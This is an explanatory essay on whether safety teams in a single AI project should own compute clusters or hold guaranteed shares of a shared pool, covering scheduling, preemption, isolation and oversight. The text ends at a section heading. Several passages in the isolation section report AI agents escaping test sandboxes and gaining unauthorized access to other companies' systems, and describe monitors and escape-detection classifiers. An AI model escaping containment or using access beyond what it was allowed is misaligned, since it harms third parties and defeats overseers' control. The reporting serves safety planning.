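# Should safety teams in a single AI project own their computers or hold guaranteed shares of a common pool?

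## What is being divided, and the two ways to divide it

Developers of large AI models train, test and study them on specialized chips, which are expensive and often scarce, so each developer must decide which teams can use the chips and when. Some teams do capability work, which is training and experiments meant to make models more capable. Safety teams do alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), evaluate models for dangerous behavior, and monitor them.

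Several companies now make this division, each for itself. Some writers on AI policy have proposed replacing these separate efforts with a single project, or have planned for the possibility that a government creates one. A single project would be one national or international organization that does all or nearly all development of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. No such project exists. If one did, its safety teams would depend on it for both chips and models. OpenAI's grant announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, already describes some alignment research as dependent on frontier models and significant compute (computing power), and often hard for independent researchers to pursue. This dependence would be greater under a single project, because a researcher turned down by its leaders could not take the idea to a competitor with a comparable model.

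The project could give its safety teams computing power in two ways. It could give them a dedicated cluster of machines, whose use they alone decide, along with their own copies of the models. Or it could put all its chips into a common pool and promise the safety teams a guaranteed share, a fraction of the pool they are entitled to whenever they ask.

### Chips, clusters and schedulers

Most of the chips being divided are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once. A large model does not fit on one of them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of six months of work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that the usual method of training needs 16 bytes of memory for each of the model's weights, the values that training adjusts. The weight itself takes 2 bytes, the correction computed at each step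 takes another 2, and the running records used to adjust those corrections take 12. A model with 123 billion weights, near the top of the laboratory's range, therefore needs almost 2,000 gigabytes. The laboratory's chips hold 80 gigabytes each, so 25 of them could just hold the model during training, with hardly any room for intermediate results. Running the same model without training it requires only the weights, which take 246 gigabytes and fit on four chips.

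In practice, developers use far more chips than the minimum so that the run finishes in a reasonable time. The Shanghai engineers profiled the training of their 123-billion-weight model across 2,048 chips. Chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results, so they need a fast network between them. A cluster is a set of chips linked by such a network and managed as one machine. The laboratory had two clusters for this work, with 2,288 and 2,416 chips. Leading developers now use much larger ones, so the Shanghai figures are a better guide to the proportions between different kinds of work than to the scale of a future single project. But in a project of any size, splitting a cluster of 4,000 chips into two of 2,000 also reduces the size of the largest run that either part can hold.

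Researchers run programs on a cluster by submitting jobs, each with a request for some number of chips. Software called a scheduler starts the jobs as chips come free, following rules that people have set. A quota is the number of chips a team may use under its guarantee. Priority is a job's place in the order in which the scheduler starts jobs. Preemption rules let the scheduler stop a running job to free its chips for a job with a stronger claim. They also make it possible to lend a team's idle chips to others on condition that the team can have them back.

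The Shanghai laboratory's scheduler reserved a quota for large pretraining runs (pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and let "best-effort" jobs use leftover chips. Evaluation jobs had lower priority and waited longest, although they were the smallest and shortest. The laboratory set these priorities to keep pretraining from waiting; the hardware did not require them. The owners of a common pool can therefore write rules that give safety work a strong claim to the chips or a very weak one.

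The amount of work lost to preemption depends on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. When a training job stops without warning, its engineers must repeat everything since the last checkpoint. If a job on *n* chips saves every *T* hours, and interruptions fall at random, each one destroys on average *nT*/2 chip-hours of work, or 500 chip-hours for a job on 1,000 chips that saves hourly. The Shanghai team lost a good deal of progress this way on an early model with 104 billion weights. A month later, for the 123-billion-weight model, the engineers saved more often and added a way to end a job gracefully and keep its current results. Even so, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* concludes that the work of recovery makes schedulers that rely on preemption a poor fit for large language models. This is a problem for any guarantee that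 depends on taking lent chips back quickly.

Checkpoints also matter because safety teams test them. To evaluate a model partway through its training, a team needs permission to load a checkpoint.

### Four kinds of safety work

Safety teams use chips for several kinds of work whose demands differ so much that a single figure for "safety compute" leaves out most of what the teams need.

Evaluations consist of many short jobs. Each job loads a checkpoint, prepares a set of questions or tasks, has the model answer, and scores the answers. In Shanghai an evaluation job typically took fewer than four chips, where a pretraining job often took more than 100, and evaluations made up most of the jobs while using little of the chip time. When the laboratory profiled one evaluation of a small model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chip was generating answers for only about half of the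 job; loading and preparation took 29.5% of the time and the checking of the finished programs another 19%. These were tests of quality, which developers run to steer training. Tests for dangerous abilities may well be heavier. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that "limit evals", which look for abilities sufficient to cause large-scale damage, will be costly to run. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work.)

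Her plan also shows why evaluations come in bursts. She would require reports on a model at regular intervals, whenever one of a list of abilities appears, and each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. According to her, company policies at the time set that factor at two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. A sixteenfold increase would therefore trigger four rounds of testing under OpenAI's factor, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's, with much quieter periods in between.

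Interpretability research and fine-tuning have a different bottleneck, which is likely to be permission to access the model's weights rather than a shortage of chips. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, so they need to read, and sometimes alter, its internal values. They can't do that through an interface that returns only text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, which safety researchers use, for instance, to test whether they can remove a bad habit or bring it back. By the Shanghai arithmetic, a researcher could run the 123-billion-weight model on four chips but would need at least 25 to fine-tune all of it. Other methods need less computing power because they adjust only a small set of added weights. Either way, the number of chips is modest by the standards of a large developer.

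Large alignment training runs are as demanding as capability work because, in hardware terms, they are the same activity. A team that believes a different training method would produce a safer model has to test it by training a model large enough for the result to be meaningful. The clearest case is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a single project that would move away from today's methods towards designs that are safe from the start, and would try to match existing models before building anything more capable. Such a program needs many linked chips for weeks at a time and loses work whenever it is interrupted.

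Monitoring runs continuously. Software, often a second AI model, reads what an AI model writes and does, and raises an alarm or blocks an action when needed. Hastings-Woodhouse gives reasons to monitor a model even before its release: someone could steal the weights of a model in internal use, its own developers could misuse it, or a sufficiently capable model could copy itself out of the company's machines before it finishes training. The monitor has to keep up with the model, so it needs more chips as the model is used more, regardless of the safety teams' budget. It also has to receive the model's outputs as they appear. The Shanghai laboratory served its models to users from a separate cluster, outside the two in the study, so a monitor for those users would have belonged there, and spare chips in either development cluster would have been little help.

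| Safety work | Chips | Timing | Access to the model | Effect of losing the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Few per job, many jobs | Bursts, at new checkpoints | Permission to run the newest checkpoint | Results come after the decision they were for |
| Interpretability and fine-tuning | A few to some dozens | Irregular | The weights and internal values | Research slows |
| Large alignment training runs | Hundreds or more, on one fast network | Weeks without a break | Weights and training code | Work since the last checkpoint is gone |
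| Monitoring | In proportion to the model's use | Constant | Live outputs and actions | The model runs unwatched, or has to stop |

### Four rights that can come apart

The claim that safety teams "own their computers" combines at least four rights: to own the chips, to decide what runs on them, to take chips back from whoever is using them, and to copy the newest model. A team can hold some of these rights without the others, though people tend to assume they come together.

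Ownership is the easiest to overrate, because it need not include the right to decide what runs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes data centers in several countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can use. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds a variant in which each founding country owns a fraction of the GPUs and may destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. Such a country could end the work on its chips, but owning them would not by itself let it choose that work. A team that rents machines from a cloud company decides everything that runs on them without owning any.

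Safety teams may have the right to recall chips they have lent, and project leaders may have the right to take chips from the safety teams. An agreement can grant one of these rights while leaving the other unsettled. The power to halt a training run is separate from both. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a run on suspicion of an extreme and imminent risk, with more senior approval required as the pause lengthens, but this would not entitle them to any of the chips left idle.

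The right to copy the model weights is the one most likely to be left out, because limiting copies improves security. Under Forethought's scheme, if the engineering proves feasible, each founding country holds a part of the encrypted weights, and nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. If that rule covered copies inside the project, even a safety team with its own large cluster would need outside consent to load a new model.

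In its full form, a dedicated cluster gives the safety teams all four rights: they hold the chips through ownership or their own budget, they alone choose the jobs, nobody can recall the chips without their consent, and they automatically receive each new checkpoint on their machines. Only the second right is essential. A project could, for example, keep legal title to the machines and still leave their use entirely to the safety teams. With a guaranteed share, the project owns everything. The safety teams choose their own jobs up to their quota, and the scheduler finds chips for them, preempting borrowers if necessary. Leaders can change the quota unless another rule prevents it. The right to copy a model is granted separately, and the teams may need it less if their jobs run where the model already is.

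For example, a project might have 100 equal blocks of chips, and its leaders might intend 20 of them for safety, the same proportion that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

With a dedicated cluster, 20 blocks are reserved for the safety teams and the other 80 serve everyone else. On a quiet day the safety teams might use five, leaving 15 idle unless the teams lend them out. When a new checkpoint arrives and the evaluators want 35 blocks for two days, they can use only 20.

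With a guaranteed share, all 100 blocks belong to the pool and the safety quota is 20. On the quiet day the safety teams again use five, and other teams can use the remaining 95. When the checkpoint arrives and the evaluators ask for 35, they are guaranteed 20. The safety teams already have five, so the scheduler has to free another 15 by interrupting other teams' jobs. How quickly it can do this depends on how those jobs save their progress and on whether the people in charge allow the interruptions. Whether the evaluators also get the 15 blocks above their quota depends on who else wants them.

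The arrangements also respond differently to changes in capacity. If the project expands to 200 blocks, a guaranteed fifth becomes 40 without any further decision, while the dedicated cluster stays at 20 until somebody buys more. If a power failure outside the dedicated cluster takes out 30 of the project's original 100 blocks, the cluster still has 20, but a fifth of the pool falls to 14.

### What the proposals for a single project specify

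People who have proposed designs for a single AI project have written a lot about hardware, but nearly all of it is about keeping outsiders away from the chips or keeping governments from seizing them.

MAGIC is the purest case of a single project, because it would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues describe machines cut off from the internet and scientists who work in separate compartments. They also allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and in some versions the consortium runs a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people reach remotely. They don't say how the consortium would divide chips among its own teams, which is understandable because safety is the whole institution's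 mandate and they draw no line between safety staff and everybody else. But the omission would soon matter. MAGIC would train models that match today's and then, if they prove safe, more capable ones, so the people who train and the people who test would want the same machines. It also isn't obvious which arrangement the security rules favor, since compartments suggest separate clusters, but keeping the weights in as few places as possible suggests a shared one.

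*Taking control* (2023) places the same consortium in a wider policy program, with closed facilities, an isolated network and strict access policies, and calls it the world's unified AGI safety project. Such projects are often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, and Hausenloy and colleagues draw the comparison with CERN's exclusive control of its collider. The name is also used for a project devoted to AI safety alone, which Forethought distinguishes from one that builds AGI. A laboratory that did only safety work would not need to reserve a share of its computers for it. *A Narrow Path* is a plan at the level of treaties and institutions. It would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then secure a stable system of international oversight, and then develop the science for powerful AI under human control.

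Forethought's own design, modeled on the international satellite organization Intelsat, is the most specific about compute, with half on United States territory and half in other founding countries. The draft treaty fixes shares of equity, voting thresholds, the location of the data centers and the ownership of the resulting models. It also requires a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for further development, which a supermajority would have to approve. But it does not specify how much of the compute goes to safety work. Since the project would hire one or more companies to do the development, the contractor would presumably divide the chips between safety and capability work. This is a little surprising, because Forethought plainly regards control over hardware as a safeguard and includes kill switches in case the United States takes over the data centers after AGI arrives.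 The same worry could apply between teams, but the design does not extend the safeguard to them.

An earlier note, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is more doubtful about having a single project. It says that merging the Western projects would not end racing altogether, because teams inside the merged project might still race one another. It also warns that a single project's checks and balances would be easier to reverse, because they would be a matter of policy and no competitor would punish the project for dropping them. A promise of 20 blocks in 100 is such a check, whether the safety teams own the blocks or hold a guaranteed share of a common pool.

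Some plans for joint development do not involve a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together, in a world where the United States controls about 75% of AI compute. Safety staff in such a partnership would at least have other frontier developers to compare themselves with or leave for.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how a centralized AGI project could be organized internally, though she takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. She gives each line of alignment research its own team. An internal audit team would examine the project's safety practices, and a separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step. A board above these teams, with powers granted by Congress, would have to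 approve the training of any large model at a new compute threshold. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before pretraining, after it, and before internal use. Much of that evidence has to come from evaluations of the model itself, and the board's power to refuse a training run would not by itself give the evaluators the chips to run them.

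## The case for clusters that safety teams control

The arguments for dedicated clusters come from a researcher who studies how governments could regulate AI through its chips, an economist who models how a developer divides its computing power, people who fund alignment research outside the AI companies, and the companies' own security staff. None of them were designing a single AI project, so their arguments need some adapting.

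The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, already runs a cluster solely for safety research. The cluster has 80 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) and its own support team, and it mainly serves researchers outside industry who could not otherwise run large models. According to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster*, more than 150 researchers use the machines, which have supported about 100 papers. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, the cluster could fully fine-tune three 123-billion-weight models at once. So a cluster reserved for safety can produce research, but this one is too small for the large alignment training runs that a single project would need.

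### Taking chips back in plain sight

In the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, explains how governments might limit access to the most capable AI. He points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but several people can't use the same advanced chip at once. Inside a project, this means that leaders who want the safety teams' cluster for a training run have to take it from the teams. Somebody must close the teams' accounts, stop their jobs and connect the machines to another network. The staff would notice that day, and anyone with an inventory could confirm it.

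In a common pool, leaders can get much the same result by editing a setting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says its researchers and customers draw on "a single, fungible pool" of computing power.

In the project with 100 blocks of chips, suppose the safety teams have a quota of 20 and are using five, while other teams borrow the remaining 15. A new checkpoint arrives, and the evaluators want all 20 blocks for the next 48 hours, or 960 block-hours. If borrowers have one hour to save their work and leave, the evaluators get 945 block-hours, more than 98% of what they were promised. If somebody has lengthened that notice to 24 hours, the evaluators get 600, or 62.5%, though their quota is still 20. They see only a slow queue, and queues are often slow for harmless reasons. Outsiders may learn of a shortfall even later.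 The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* recounts that Jan Leike, after leaving OpenAI, indicated that the company had not given its Superalignment team the promised compute.

A shared pool can also be audited, because its scheduler can log every change to its rules and an outsider can read the log. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require AI companies to devote a minimum fraction of their compute to safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check. This doesn't require separate machines. A dedicated cluster is still easier to check, because counting machines takes less expertise than interpreting scheduler rules, and the safety staff can notice a missing cluster without an auditor. But this advantage is modest wherever competent auditors have full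 access.

A separate cluster also does little to show what its chips are used for. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference (running a finished model), but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It would prefer to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. That deterrent would mostly disappear in a single project, which has no competitors of the same kind and might well forbid publication for security reasons. The project would need the AI Futures Project's fallback, which is to have auditors judge whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much it helps capability. A dedicated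 cluster would need this auditing as much as a pool would.

Visibility is useful only if the people who see the change can object to it. In a closed project, those people are probably a board rather than the press. A board could insist on notice before anyone reassigns a safety cluster, but it could insist on the same before anyone changes a quota or a preemption rule.

### Findings that leaders dislike

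The underlying conflict, as Gan describes it, is that compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. Every request from a safety team therefore leaves less compute for somebody else, often the person who has to approve it.

Suppose researchers suspect the training method for the next model teaches it to hide its mistakes. To find out, they need several hundred chips for two weeks, and a positive result would delay the model. If they have to ask a manager responsible for the release date, the manager learns what they are looking for and has a motive to block the experiment. The manager can do that without refusing, by asking for a smaller experiment or suggesting that they wait until after the release. After a few such answers, some researchers will stop asking. A team with its own cluster can run the experiment and argue about the result afterwards.

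Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, makes a broader argument for independence. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, she says that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She was explaining why OpenAI supports the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute that gives researchers grants and access to compute. But even these teams are only partly independent of OpenAI, which provided £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute.

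Since a guaranteed share also lets safety teams choose their jobs, a dedicated cluster has an advantage here only if the project's leaders can alter the share or monitor how the teams use it. Technology can partly prevent monitoring. Apple, Google and Meta already run services designed so that the company hosting the machines can't read the work on them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cautions that this protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption, since users must still trust the hardware manufacturer and the systems that check for abuse, among others. Such protection would make casual snooping harder, but leaders could still cut the teams' share.

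A more serious limit on the argument is that controlling chips does not protect the people who use them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes that they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI's research leaders dispute this in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, saying that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Which account is right is not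 clear from the public record, but on either one, having their own cluster would not have kept the researchers in their jobs.

Leaders can also reorganize the team that holds the cluster. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models, lost two heads in under a year. A spokesperson then told Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that several teams now shared its work. If the original team had controlled a cluster, management would have decided who inherited it, even though the cluster was meant to be independent of management. Rights over a cluster therefore need to belong to a body that management can't dissolve, such as a board or an authority outside the program like the one NASA gives its engineers.

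It may also be hard to say who belongs to the safety teams. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the data firm Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff. Anthropic told Mint that the figure was too low because safety was "not siloed into one function". In a project organized that way, many people doing safety work would have no claim on a cluster reserved for a safety department.

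The blogger thezvi argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game any rule will manage it, so no set of commitments works without a strong safety culture. Rules still help, because a rule that is awkward to break at least slows people down. But leaders who want to weaken a safety team can also do so without taking its chips.

### Planning a long experiment

Researchers won't start a large alignment training run if they expect to lose the chips halfway through, and longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose that leaders recall lent or promised chips at random, on average once every four weeks. The chance that a job lasting *w* weeks finishes without interruption is then e^(−*w*/4), which is 93% for a two-day evaluation but only 22% for a six-week training run.

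With frequent checkpoints, each recall would delay the team's work but destroy little of it. A six-week run would face 1.5 recalls on average, and if the chips came back a week after each one, the run would take about seven and a half weeks. In a project that makes a major decision every couple of months, that delay could make the results arrive too late to inform the decision. A team that can't count on its chips will also favor short studies of small models, even when the important question concerns large ones.

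Gan's model provides another reason to commit chips to safety teams early. In it, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so earlier work protects more of what follows. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in his baseline scenario and falls to 51% when customers give up compute for safety research and much of it is used early. These figures follow from the risks he assumes, and he does not present them as forecasts. His conclusion about timing is more useful than the percentages, but it also depends on his assumptions, including that the danger ends when AI reaches a certain level.

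He also considers that leaders might object to a fixed promise because it limits their choices before anyone knows which safety research will work. In the cases he tests, committing to a constant share has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. This supports a firm commitment, but he models a share of a growing total, which is closer to a guaranteed share than to a fixed set of machines.

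A guaranteed share could make planning as easy as a dedicated cluster does if nobody could interrupt jobs within the quota and leaders could not change the quota in the middle of a run. Ease of planning therefore favors a dedicated cluster only to the extent that those guarantees are less reliable than owning the computers. A dedicated cluster also constrains planning, because a team needs chips from elsewhere to run any experiment too large for it.

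### Isolating dangerous tests

Some safety tests are dangerous. To find out whether a model can break into computers, evaluators may switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, then give it a target. It seems natural to run such tests on machines that aren't connected to anything else.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out detailed isolation requirements. The previous month, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

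The new rules require a stronger sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach) for any workload that runs untrusted code, including code that a model has written. They also require one for software that a model's output could compromise while being processed. OpenAI has added controls to separate riskier workloads from the internet, designed so that a single compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which give an account permanent access instead of access for a particular task. The strictest safeguards apply to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyberattack abilities.

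OpenAI did not require separate hardware for any of this, but the removal of shared services gives advocates of dedicated clusters their best technical point. Many jobs rely on a shared service, such as file storage or a login system, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to reach all of them. A common pool always needs one shared service, the scheduler, which must be able to start and stop jobs on every machine. Its operators can harden the scheduler and limit its privileges, but a cluster with its own scheduler, storage and accounts can be cut off from the rest of the project altogether.

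A separate cluster would also be less disruptive to shut off in an emergency. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches built into future machines because much of today's safety work is in software and "assumes that your hardware is secure". A separate cluster already has a crude kill switch, since someone can unplug it without stopping anyone else's work. In a pool, disconnecting the affected machines may also stop other teams' jobs, which may make the people in charge hesitate.

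But separate machines may still be poorly isolated. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The tests took place in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. A cluster that safety teams control could fail in the same way, and the risk might be higher if a small group had to secure it alone.

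Anthropic's remedies mostly concern software and procedure. The company moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, retired some shared internal services, and now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape its test environment and stops the action. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and should first have the model try to get out, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is also reviewing isolation in the environments that its outside partners run. A common pool could apply all these measures to an isolated group of machines.

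How fully a cyber test can be isolated depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's default for these tests permits one outside connection, to the interface through which the test environment sends requests to the model. The test can then run on separate machines from the model, but the two remain linked. If the safety teams hold their own copy of the model, they can cut that link, but the project then has a second copy of the weights to protect from theft.

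Another problem for the isolation argument is that capability teams run dangerous workloads too. They do a great deal of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and models may write and execute code at enormous scale during it. OpenAI's new monitoring covers both such training and evaluations when its more capable models use tools. A project that ran its safety tests in a separate cluster would still have to secure its training runs to a similar standard, and the common pool would then be fit for most safety tests too.

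Monitoring also limits how private a safety cluster could be. OpenAI's system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Safety teams could hardly claim an exemption from such monitoring for the tests most likely to go wrong, but they could ask for alerts to go to security staff rather than to the managers whose models they are testing.

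OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. If a 20-block cluster ran only monitored inference and had to supply its own monitors, they would take up more than three blocks. A separate cluster would also face security stoppages. After the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then cleared the runs one by one, giving safety and alignment work priority for the new environments. A project would have the same reason to pause such runs on a safety team's machines.

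On balance, the need for isolation justifies some separate machines for the most dangerous tests, especially tests of models without their safeguards. It doesn't justify separate machines for interpretability research or routine evaluations. It also has little bearing on who should control the isolated machines, since the project's security staff could run them just as well as the safety teams, as long as the evaluators could use them when needed.

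### What the project would still supply

A safety team's own cluster would still depend on the project for electricity, administrators, replacement chips and models. The strength of the case for control therefore depends on the terms on which the project provides these resources.

Companies often depend on someone else's building and power, and OpenAI accepts this too. It gave up a plan to finance its own data centers because lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. But OpenAI can sue its suppliers if they break their contracts. A safety team usually can't sue its own employer, so it would need a board or an outside regulator to make the company keep supplying space and power. Cutting the team's power would at least be conspicuous, as the visibility argument requires.

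Administrators are a greater weakness because they can more easily use their power without being noticed. Someone with full administrative access can read files, stop jobs or lock users out. If the cluster's administrators report to the head of capability work, the safety teams control it largely in name only. The Center for AI Safety deals with this by having its own support staff. Under its *New Project Approval Form*, users must still submit each new research project to its staff for permission, but the people who decide work for a safety organization. Securing a cluster that holds frontier models would take far more people than supporting 80 older chips. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and no safety team could supply that many people itself. The realistic choice is for safety teams to share the project's security engineers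 but keep day-to-day administrators who report to them.

A safety cluster that gets no new chips loses its share of compute as the project grows. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months during an 18-month period of rapid progress. A cluster that started with 20% of the total would have 10% after six months, 5% after a year and 2.5% at the end. In his model, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so the loss would be severe even if every original chip still worked. The safety teams would have no visible act to object to, because nobody would have taken anything from them. Advocates of dedicated clusters can answer by demanding a rule that a fixed fraction of each chip purchase goes to safety. The cluster would then depend on a promised percentage, as a guaranteed share does, but the safety teams would keep the chips already delivered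 if the project later broke the promise.

Of all the things safety teams depend on the project for, access to models is the one that owning hardware helps with least. OpenAI's program for building data centers with other countries would put its models on machines outside its premises, yet OpenAI insists that nobody gain access without its "direct approval". A single project could likewise give its safety teams full control of a cluster but still decide which models they may load onto it.

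## The case for a guaranteed share of a common pool

If the safety teams have to get their models from the project anyway, they may do better with a guaranteed share of its computers than with computers of their own. Most of the evidence for this comes from engineers who run shared clusters at companies and universities. These engineers wanted to save money and shorten queues, so their results show how well a guarantee works technically, but are little help in predicting whether leaders would honor one that had become inconvenient.

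### More chips when the work needs them

In the 100-block project, a new checkpoint gives the evaluators 70 block-days of work, enough to fill 35 blocks for two days. On a dedicated cluster of 20 blocks, this takes three and a half days, even if every other safety job stops. With a guaranteed share of 20 blocks in a common pool, the evaluators can finish in two days if other teams leave 15 blocks free. If the leaders decide on the third day whether to continue training, evaluators on the dedicated cluster will still be testing.

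The 15 extra blocks come with weaker rights than the first 20. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how this works at Runway, which trains video-generation models. A team's own queue can use only its reserved chips. Extra jobs go into a shared queue, which runs on chips that other teams leave idle and returns them when those teams want them back. Evaluations suit this arrangement because they are short jobs, so interrupting one wastes little work. They also take little chip time from the other teams. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a scheduler built at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, reports that in clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, jobs on fewer than eight GPUs make up over 90% of all jobs but use less than 10% of the GPU time.

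The largest body of evidence on borrowing comes from Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of activity on 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 of the company's departments. Alibaba sells its departments high-priority time, which nobody can interrupt, and cheaper low-priority time, which high-priority jobs can interrupt. Departments ran 94.1% of their training at high priority and 98.6% of their offline inference, which includes model evaluation, at low priority. Safety teams would probably make the same choice, using their guaranteed share for long training runs and borrowing for most evaluations.

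A pool can also fit experiments too large for a safety cluster. The project could lend a team 50 blocks for a four-week alignment run, but it would have to clear the space first. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulates clearing space for a large run, using records of real jobs. At 18:00 the scheduler receives notice that a training run needing more than 1,200 machines will arrive at 22:00, and it stops giving those machines new work. By the time the run arrives, almost all of them are free, but the fraction of the cluster in use has fallen from 0.9 to below 0.5.

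Without such planning, a large job can wait a very long time. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes two teams with equal priority, one of which keeps submitting small jobs. Whenever a few chips come free, a small job takes them, so the other team's large job never has enough to start. NVIDIA's remedy is to count each team's past use when dividing the chips beyond the guaranteed shares. A safety team that had used few chips for a month would then have a better claim to a large allocation.

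A share of the pool can also give safety teams access to new chips each time the project buys them, while a dedicated cluster ages. At Alibaba, low-priority jobs took 69% of the time on the powerful H800 chip and only 17% on the older A10, so borrowers were not limited to older hardware. The guarantee has to specify the kind of chip, however. Kant gives each team a separate quota for every GPU model, so the scheduler can't substitute 20 old chips for 20 promised new ones.

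However, the Alibaba evidence from Li and colleagues excludes the pretraining of the very largest models, which they say typically runs on dedicated clusters with cutting-edge hardware. If a single project reserved its newest machines for its main training run in the same way, the safety teams' guaranteed share would not include the chips they most wanted. To prevent this, a promise of 20% would have to cover all the project's chips, including those reserved for pretraining.

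Finally, the safety teams can lend what they don't need. High-priority jobs at Alibaba claimed 68% of the chips on average, and low-priority jobs brought the total to 93%. Runway raised its utilization by more than 20 percentage points through lending, and Kafonek and Dorsey estimate that 30 idle machines can waste tens of thousands of dollars a day. Lending also helps safety teams keep their share, since every other team could cite 15 idle blocks as a reason to take them away.

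### Working where others build the models

The integration argument is that safety staff should work alongside the people who build the models. Consistent with this, neither Anthropic's organization nor the plan for MAGIC confines safety to a separate department.

The argument is strongest for work that changes how the project trains its models. Suppose a safety researcher finds a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive people. The method is useful only if it works with the project's current code, data and hardware, and if the people who train the next model adopt it. A researcher who works in the common pool tests the method on the project's current system from the start. A researcher with a separate cluster has to copy the training system and keep the copy up to date, and may still find that the method fails on the main system.

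Separate clusters tend to end up running different software. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026) explain in *Borrowing the Night* that Runway keeps research and customer service in different clusters partly so that each can use its own versions of GPU drivers and other software. That freedom helps a company that wants to try risky upgrades without disturbing its customers. For safety teams that test other people's models, the difference in software adds another possible explanation for every strange result. Moving machines between clusters is also slow. Runway takes 20 to 60 minutes to remove a machine from one cluster and rebuild it in the other, whereas within a single cluster the scheduler only has to reassign it.

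But Runway's main reason for the separation was that a runaway research job, or an account with overly broad permissions, could otherwise take down the service customers use. This counts against complete integration, because a single project would have the same reason to keep the monitors of its live models away from experimental work, even if its alignment researchers shared everything else.

Integration also makes auditing harder. People who work on both safety and capability can charge a capability experiment to the safety quota, perhaps in good faith, and the scheduler classifies the job only by the label they give it.

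### How a scheduler keeps the promise

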